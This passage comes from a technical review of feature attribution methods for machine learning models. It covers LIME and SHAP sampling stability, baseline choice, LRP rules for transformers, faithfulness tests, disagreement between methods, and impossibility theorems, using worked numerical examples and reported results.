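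The version of LIME they studied picks features one at a time, taking whichever correlates best with what the linear model has yet to explain. When two candidates are almost tied, the random copies decide between them. S-LIME tests at each step whether the leading candidate would probably lead again in a fresh sample. If not, it raises the number of copies from $n$ to

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

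Here $Z_p$ is the current lead, measured in standard errors, and $Z_\alpha$ is the lead the test requires. If the current lead is 0.5 and the test requires 1.645, the number of copies rises from 1,000 to about 10,800.

Zhou and colleagues compared runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. They averaged the index over pairs from 20 runs, for the tumour model and for a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours.

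| Features selected | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top four | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top five | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

(The sepsis columns are for one of two patients tested.)

The improvement takes more computing time. LIME used 1,000 copies throughout, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumour model and 100,000 for the sepsis model. More copies also help less when features are nearly tied. In the tumour case, two features had almost the same local effect, and the one ranked fifth kept changing. If two features are equally important, no sample size will separate them, and it would be more accurate to report a tie. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few features may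 be a poor approximation of a recurrent network, even if it is stable.

The kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance, can make the sampling problem far worse. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyses LIME's default width for images, 0.25. If an image is cut into 20 regions, a copy with one region missing gets a weight of $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. A typical copy, with ten regions missing, gets about $10^{-70}$. Only about two copies in 100,000 have fewer than two regions missing. Almost every copy therefore has almost no weight, so the penalty term pushes all the scores towards zero, and what remains is largely noise. In the paper's tests, the Jaccard index for the top 20 regions was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies.

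Tan and colleagues make LIME more stable by drawing copies near the input more often, instead of drawing all copies with equal probability and then giving most of them very little weight. Their GLIME-Binomial method approaches the same explanation as LIME with far fewer copies. They report stable results with 200 to 400.

At the default width, however, that stability is suspect. GLIME-Binomial's formula keeps each region with probability $1/(1+e^{-16})$, or 0.9999999. For an image with 20 regions, the chance that any of 400 copies is missing a region is below one in a thousand. A regression on 400 unchanged images cannot separate the effects of the regions, so its scores would be perfectly stable but useless. At a width of 1, the method keeps each region with a probability of 0.73, and comparing the copies becomes meaningful. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, avoids the problem by adding noise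 to the input instead of removing regions, but it then measures the effect of small changes rather than the effect of removing a region.

LIME's scores also depend on the width of the neighbourhood it samples, and sampling more perturbed copies of the input does not show which width is right. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) describes a model in which only one feature matters. Narrow and wide neighbourhoods give that feature similar scores far from the boundary between two classes, but considerably different scores close to it. Both scores can be accurate summaries of their own neighbourhoods. According to *Green LIME* (2025), researchers still disagree about how to choose the width. Fitting LIME to existing training data removes the randomness of sampling, but *OptiLIME* (2020) points out that the fit may then be bad where training examples are sparse.

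### Estimating Shapley values

SHAP has the same sampling problem whenever there are too many subsets to enumerate. A standard estimator draws random orders of the features and averages what each feature adds. Its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

Amortisation, a newer approach, trains a separate network to produce Shapley values directly. Training takes a lot of computation, but each explanation then needs only a single pass through the network, and repeated runs give identical results. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared such a network with KernelSHAP, run on a large sample, using tables of financial and medical data. The two methods ranked the same feature first in 80% of cases when values for the absent features were drawn from the data regardless of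 the known ones, and in 63% when those values had to be consistent with the known ones.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call this high fidelity and say the differences between value functions come from their definitions, not from estimation error. That is hard to accept for the second value function, where the network missed the top feature more than a third of the time. Amortisation removes the variation between runs, but a network that is wrong about an input will make the same error every time, so users who check only whether runs agree will not notice it.

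### What counts as a missing feature

Even without sampling error, the scores depend on how an absent feature is represented. In the saturation example, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5 cut the score from 0.993 to 0.075. No estimator can fix this, because the user has to choose the baseline. Averaging over many baselines from a dataset avoids reliance on one arbitrary point, but the user still has to choose the dataset. For example, comparing a rejected loan applicant with all customers answers a different question from comparing them with accepted customers.

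For SHAP, the main dispute is whether to fill in absent features independently of the known ones. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, and in the data $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, both +1 or both −1 with equal chance. The average output is 0 and the output at $(1,1)$ is 1, so the scores for that input must add up to 1.

With independent filling, the value of $x_2$ doesn't affect how $x_1$ is filled in, so $x_2$ never adds anything and the scores are (1, 0). With conditioning, $x_1$ is filled in as 1 once $x_2 = 1$ is known. Whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

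Independent filling suits a developer who wants to know which features the model uses. The model does not use $x_2$, so changing $x_2$ alone would not change the output. Conditioning could lead an auditor to think that a lender's model uses gender when it only uses something correlated with gender.

But independent filling queries the model on the input $(1,-1)$, which never occurs. The function $11x_1 - 10x_2$ gives the same output as $x_1$ on every input that does occur, but independent filling scores it (11, −10). Conditioning gives (0.5, 0.5) for both functions because it uses only possible inputs. Conditioning is therefore useful for finding which information in a record predicts the output, including information the model picks up through a proxy, but neither method shows both this and which features the model uses directly.

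### A criticism that applies to both

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argued in 2023 that SHAP scores can mislead even when computed exactly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They used small functions to show that SHAP can give a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a larger score.

A function of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, is enough to reproduce the effect. The output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, the output is 4 if $x_2 = 0$ and 0 if $x_2 = 1$. At the input $(1,1)$, the first feature alone guarantees the output, and the second makes no difference. The usual value function, the average output given the known features, has these values:

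$$v(\emptyset)=1.5,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=0.5,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1$$

Adding $x_1$ first lowers the average by 0.5, and adding it second raises the average by 0.5, so its score is 0. The score of $x_2$ is −0.5. Because the features are independent, conditioning gives the same result as filling in the missing features independently.

In 2024, they and Olivier Letoffe proposed keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the value function. One of their alternatives sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, the scores become (1, 0), which is correct if they are meant to show which features determine the output.

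The original scores still correctly describe how expectations change when a feature's value is learned. If $x_1$ is unknown, learning that $x_2 = 1$ does lower the expected output. But the criticism shows that a SHAP score does not measure what the prediction depends on at this input, which is how many users read it. The repair is harder to apply to large models because it requires checking every possible value of the remaining features. For continuous outputs, someone must also decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same prediction.

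### Evidence from correlated data

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested how much correlation between features affects attributions. They generated data with 50,000 rows and 50 features, made the target a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and trained four kinds of model. They compared the true ranking of the weights with the rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and repeated this 500 times. With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated features, the median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs were negative, even though the typical correlation between two features was only about 0.2.

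A bad score here can reflect the model as well as the explanation. The true ranking comes from the process that generated the data, and a model trained on correlated features may rely on different ones, so even an accurate explanation of that model would score badly. The experiment still shows that users should not read an attribution as a finding about the process that generated the data.

Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional SHAP too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use with many features. They suggest reporting scores for groups of related features instead. In the example with two identical features, this resolves the dispute because the pair gets a total of 1 under either value function. However, the user no longer learns which of the two the model uses, and groups are hard to define when many features are correlated.

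In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) measure several kinds of instability on one scale. Their index is $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the attribution after a small disturbance, such as input noise, a redundant feature or a slight update of the model. They report widespread failures for SHAP and Integrated Gradients and better results for measures of statistical dependence, such as mutual information. But as they acknowledge, those measures describe a whole dataset rather than explain single predictions, so small disturbances should change them much less.

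Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight value functions and found none that was best on every measure. The most selective one, which concentrated the scores on few features, was also the most sensitive to small input changes. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, no value function's explanations reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out modest effects. Several made the reviewers more confident. With conditional SHAP, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times those without an explanation. Developers can also deliberately build models that mislead LIME and SHAP, which makes such confidence riskier.

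## Whether an attribution is faithful, and whether combining methods helps

An attribution's scores can be wrong even if they depend on the trained weights and stay the same from run to run. LRP is a good test case for faithfulness because its rules aim to conserve relevance, which can be mistaken for a guarantee that the scores are right. Researchers also had to rewrite those rules for transformers.

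### Why LRP needs different rules for different layers

LRP's basic rule suits layers that add up weighted inputs, because each input contributes a separate term. Transformers also multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input, and the rule fails for these operations.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a set of activations $x_i$ and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the activations by the same positive number therefore leaves each output $y$ unchanged, and any smooth function with this property satisfies

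$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

Gradient times input, which LRP's basic rule closely resembles, therefore produces scores that cancel out, so no net relevance gets past the layer. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) call this "relevance collapse" in *RelP*. The usual fix is to treat the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the layer linear and lets the relevance pass through intact.

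An attention layer lets each token (a word or part of a word) use information from the others. It computes a table of weights $A$ with the softmax function, which makes each token's weights positive and sum to one, then uses them to mix the tokens' values $V$ into the output $O = AV$. Both $A$ and $V$ depend on the input, so the output contains products of input-dependent terms. For a product $ab$, gradient times input assigns $ab$ to each factor, so the total relevance is $2ab$, twice the product.

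In 2022, Ali and colleagues dealt with this by treating $A$ as fixed and sending all the relevance through $V$, a method now called CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues objected in 2024 that this ignores how the model computes its attention weights. Their method, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to each factor and passes the half for $A$ back through the softmax using a linear approximation.

AttnLRP does far better than gradient methods on occlusion tests. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) hid the most relevant patches of an image first, then repeated the test with the least relevant first, and measured the area between the two output curves. For a vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 1.46, Integrated Gradients 0.10 and random attributions −0.02.

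Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, found that earlier rules also lost relevance by assigning none to the position codes that transformers need to represent word order. When the model adds a position code $P_i$ to a token's embedding $E_i$, the new rule gives the code the share $P_i/(P_i+E_i)$ of the relevance. Llama models instead rotate the attention vectors in every layer, so the method collects positional relevance layer by layer. The final score for a token adds up only the positive contributions, so the scores no longer sum to the output, even though the new rules were meant to prevent relevance from being lost.

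On film reviews, the method reduced one measure of output error by 14.5% for Llama 2 7B and by 39% for TinyLlama, compared with AttnLRP. The 51% given in the paper's text matches a variant that uses positional relevance alone. On images, the method did better when the least relevant patches were removed first, but worse in three of six tests when the most relevant were removed first.

These repairs normally need new code for each architecture. Lee and Millan Arias avoid this with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Software already records these operations to compute gradients, but it does not always keep the numbers that LRP needs. For instance, the slope of $a+b$ is 1 for both terms, so the software does not need to store $a$ and $b$. DynamicLRP waits to divide the relevance between them until it has recovered their values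 from elsewhere in the record. With 47 rules, it covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, speech and text.

Coverage shows only that LRP can run on a model, and its scores may still be wrong. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on four of the 15 models. DynamicLRP equalled AttnLRP on the vision transformer and scored 1.77 against 1.69 for an older LRP library on the image network VGG16. The user still has to choose rules for each model. For the vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax and varied the strength of the γ-rule by layer.

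The test on text is less convincing. Two language models answered questions by selecting a phrase from a passage, and the highest-scored token lay inside the model's own answer in 97.5% and 98.6% of cases. A method that highlighted the answer would score 100% without examining the network or showing why the model chose that phrase.

### Does conserving relevance make the scores right?

Conservation fixes only the total relevance, so two rules can both satisfy it and still assign very different values. For contributions of 3 and −2.9, the basic rule gave relevances of 30 and −29, which add up to 1. Splitting the relevance in proportion to absolute size, as Lee and Millan Arias suggest for additions, would give 0.51 and 0.49, which also add up to 1.

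*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's rule for products can give two different attributions for the same function. The paper compares them with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one feature is removed. Its example is $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$, where the output is 24. The table adds the Shapley values for a baseline of zero.

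| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Both LRP rows conserve relevance, but the order of multiplication determines whether $x_1$ or $x_3$ gets the largest score. You et al. found the same effect in two small attention networks without a softmax that shared weights and computed the same function of an image. The networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Such a difference may be acceptable when explaining how a network carries out its computation, but it is not acceptable when explaining how the output depends on the input.

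You et al. then compared LRP with leave-one-out on BERT, an older language model, using two sets of film reviews. On the short texts of SST, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, which skips the softmax. On the longer reviews of IMDB, it was 0.25 and 0.26. Applying CP-LRP's rule to one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers. They suspect that AttnLRP's straight-line approximation of the softmax lowers the correlation, because it can miss the large effect of removing a word altogether.

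However, leave-one-out is a poor benchmark for long texts. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", removing either word may change little, so both score near zero. On IMDB, You and colleagues also ran an occlusion test that compares removing the least relevant words first with removing the most relevant first. Leave-one-out scored 3.14, less than half the score of AttnLRP (6.36) or CP-LRP (6.75). A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence that LRP is unfaithful. The product example is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing LRP with another method.

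### LRP inside a language model

The manifesto proposed using mechanistic interpretability to get independent evidence for attributions. RelP instead uses an attribution method, LRP, to locate the parts of a language model that produce a behaviour. The standard technique for this, activation patching, runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes. This is slow because each component needs its own run.

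A faster method, attribution patching, estimates the change from a gradient. If a component's activation is $n$ in the first run and $n'$ in the second, and $L$ is the output measure, the estimate is

$$(n' - n)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

RelP replaces the gradient with LRP's coefficient $\rho$, the factor that turns an activation into its relevance. Two forward passes and one backward pass then give an estimate for every component.

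Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "After Tom and Anna went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". The second prompt swaps the two names' roles. They used 100 pairs of prompts and eight models, and computed the correlation between each estimate and the result of activation patching. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Feed-forward layers, gradient | Feed-forward layers, RelP | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP | Attention, gradient | Attention, RelP |
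|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

(The residual stream is the running total that carries information from layer to layer.)

RelP beat the gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, losing only on the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. It used no special rule for attention, so the gains came from the rules for other parts, such as normalisation and activation functions. The correlations were much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so RelP may not work as well on still larger ones.

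A second experiment tested RelP on finding the components of Pythia-70M, a small model, that make a verb agree with its subject. RelP found sets of components about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps along its path. Faithfulness here is the share of the model's performance that remains when only the selected components stay active.

These results make LRP useful to mechanistic interpretability, but they do not supply the independent evidence the manifesto called for. If LRP produces both the heatmap and the list of important components, an error in its rules can affect both. Activation patching provides the independent check by changing the model's activations and measuring the effect.

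### When agreement between methods is evidence

The manifesto's portfolio, which combines several methods by vote, assumes that they all measure the same thing. But methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

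Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, assume that only one attribution is truly faithful, so they infer that when methods disagree, some must be unfaithful. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two methods is correct, and the product example supports them. Leave-one-out gives 24 and the Shapley value gives 8. Both are right, because the first measures the effect of removing a feature and the second measures a share of the total, so a vote between them would settle nothing.

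Voting also assumes that the methods' errors are largely independent. Suppose that $m$ methods do measure the same thing, that their errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $r$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

Averaging six methods reduces the typical error to 41% of a single method's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error falls only to 76%, and adding more methods cannot bring it below 71%.

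Nobody can measure these correlations on a real network without knowing the correct scores, but similarities between the methods' formulas are a reason to expect high correlations. Deng and colleagues report that LRP with the ε-rule, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all fit one formula based on modified gradients. They also write simple occlusion, the Shapley value and RISE as weighted averages of the changes in output when features are masked. Combining these seven methods may therefore provide little more than two independent estimates.

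Attribution methods are most likely to agree on simple models, where their agreement is least needed. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, leave-one-out and the Shapley value all give each feature its value times its weight. Close agreement on a complicated model may mean that the model is nearly linear around that input, or only that the methods share a flaw.

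### What happens when scores are averaged

Bakish and colleagues test combined attributions directly, reporting results for AttnLRP, for positional relevance alone and for the two together. The figures measure the error in the model's output, so lower is better. The generation test gives the model the most relevant words first, and the pruning test removes the least relevant words first.

| Model and test | AttnLRP | Position only | Combined |
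|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, generation | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Llama 2 7B, pruning | 6.55 | 6.82 | 6.33 |
| TinyLlama, generation | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| TinyLlama, pruning | 4.03 | 3.95 | 4.08 |

The combination was best for Llama 2 7B. For TinyLlama, it did worse than positional relevance alone in one test and worse than either signal alone in the other. This is a favourable case for combining the two signals because they come from the same backward pass, but adding a weaker signal could still make the result worse.

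Averaging can also change what the scores describe. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. Either order of two such features is then equally likely. The paper's remedy is to average SHAP scores over an ensemble of models. If half of the models rely on one feature and half on its near-copy, the two features' average scores are nearly equal. This describes the ensemble fairly, but a bank that uses only one of the models still needs to know which feature that model relies on.

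### What the scores cannot reveal, however many methods vote

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that users who infer a model's behaviour from attribution scores can fail to do better than random guessing when the method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are. Linear means that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, which include ordinary neural networks.

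An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the two models are $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1. But at the input, the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is −1. A user who sees only the score cannot tell whether a slight increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. The example requires a model whose slope can change between the baseline and the input, and a baseline outside the small region that the user asks about.

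Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's conditions, and the theorem shows that satisfying them is not enough. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once, which makes disagreement unavoidable.

Voting among complete and linear methods does not avoid this result. They all give $f$ and $g$ the same score, so their vote is unanimous but cannot distinguish the two. In the paper's more general version, all such methods give a single model the same score for a fixed baseline. A plain gradient, which is not complete, would distinguish $f$ from $g$ because it gives 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, but the other methods would overrule it in a majority vote. The list of hypotheses that the manifesto prefers would still include the gradient's answer, but as an implausible one because too few methods voted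 for it.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about much simpler functions, with just one group of correlated features. For example, if the function is $x_1x_2$ and the input is $(1,1)$, setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero. To predict all three changes by addition, the two features' scores would each have to be 1 but sum to 1, which is impossible. Averaging cannot help, because the average of several lists of single-feature scores is another such list. Scoring the pair as a group does work, so the paper proposes grouped scores.

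Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation teaches the user anything about the model beyond the prediction itself. They start with a class of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. The prediction $f(x_0)$ narrows the class to a set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, and the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if

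$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

where $R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels on $n$ points.

A gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, because such a function can change its slope in a tiny region around $x_0$ and stay the same almost everywhere else. Gradients become informative if the slopes are bounded and cannot change too fast. SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth when $n$ is large enough, but not for trees of unlimited depth.

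The title is stronger than the theorems, which cover only particular kinds of explanation and particular classes of functions. The standard for being informative is also demanding. For a sum of single-feature functions, SHAP recovers exactly what each feature contributes relative to its average. It still counts as uninformative if those functions can be trees of any depth, because the scores at one point reveal too little about the model elsewhere. This may not matter to someone who only wants to divide up one prediction, but it should matter to an auditor who wants to know how the model treats similar applicants.

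A vote cannot be more informative than the full list of explanations it is based on, since anyone with the list can work out the vote. Günther and colleagues analyse methods one at a time, so their theorems leave open whether a list can be informative when no single entry is. Their own remedy is to pair a gradient with a guarantee of how fast it can change within a stated distance, which makes the gradient informative for every differentiable function with bounded slopes.

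### Using one explanation to guide the search for another

Another way to combine explanations, without a vote, is to use one to suggest what to test and then query the model. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, do this for language models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. A model can name the features behind its decision with almost no extra computation, but across three language models and ten datasets, these self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Post-hoc methods were considerably more reliable but needed far more computation.

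The Ellmer system uses the self-explanation as a first guess about which features matter and concentrates the post-hoc search there. Its explanations were comparable in quality to those of the post-hoc methods, at as little as a tenth of the cost. Because the weak self-explanation only guides the search, it has less influence on the result than the post-hoc method does. A wrong guess can still steer the search away from a feature that matters, and there are fewer features to miss in short records with named fields than in a long document.
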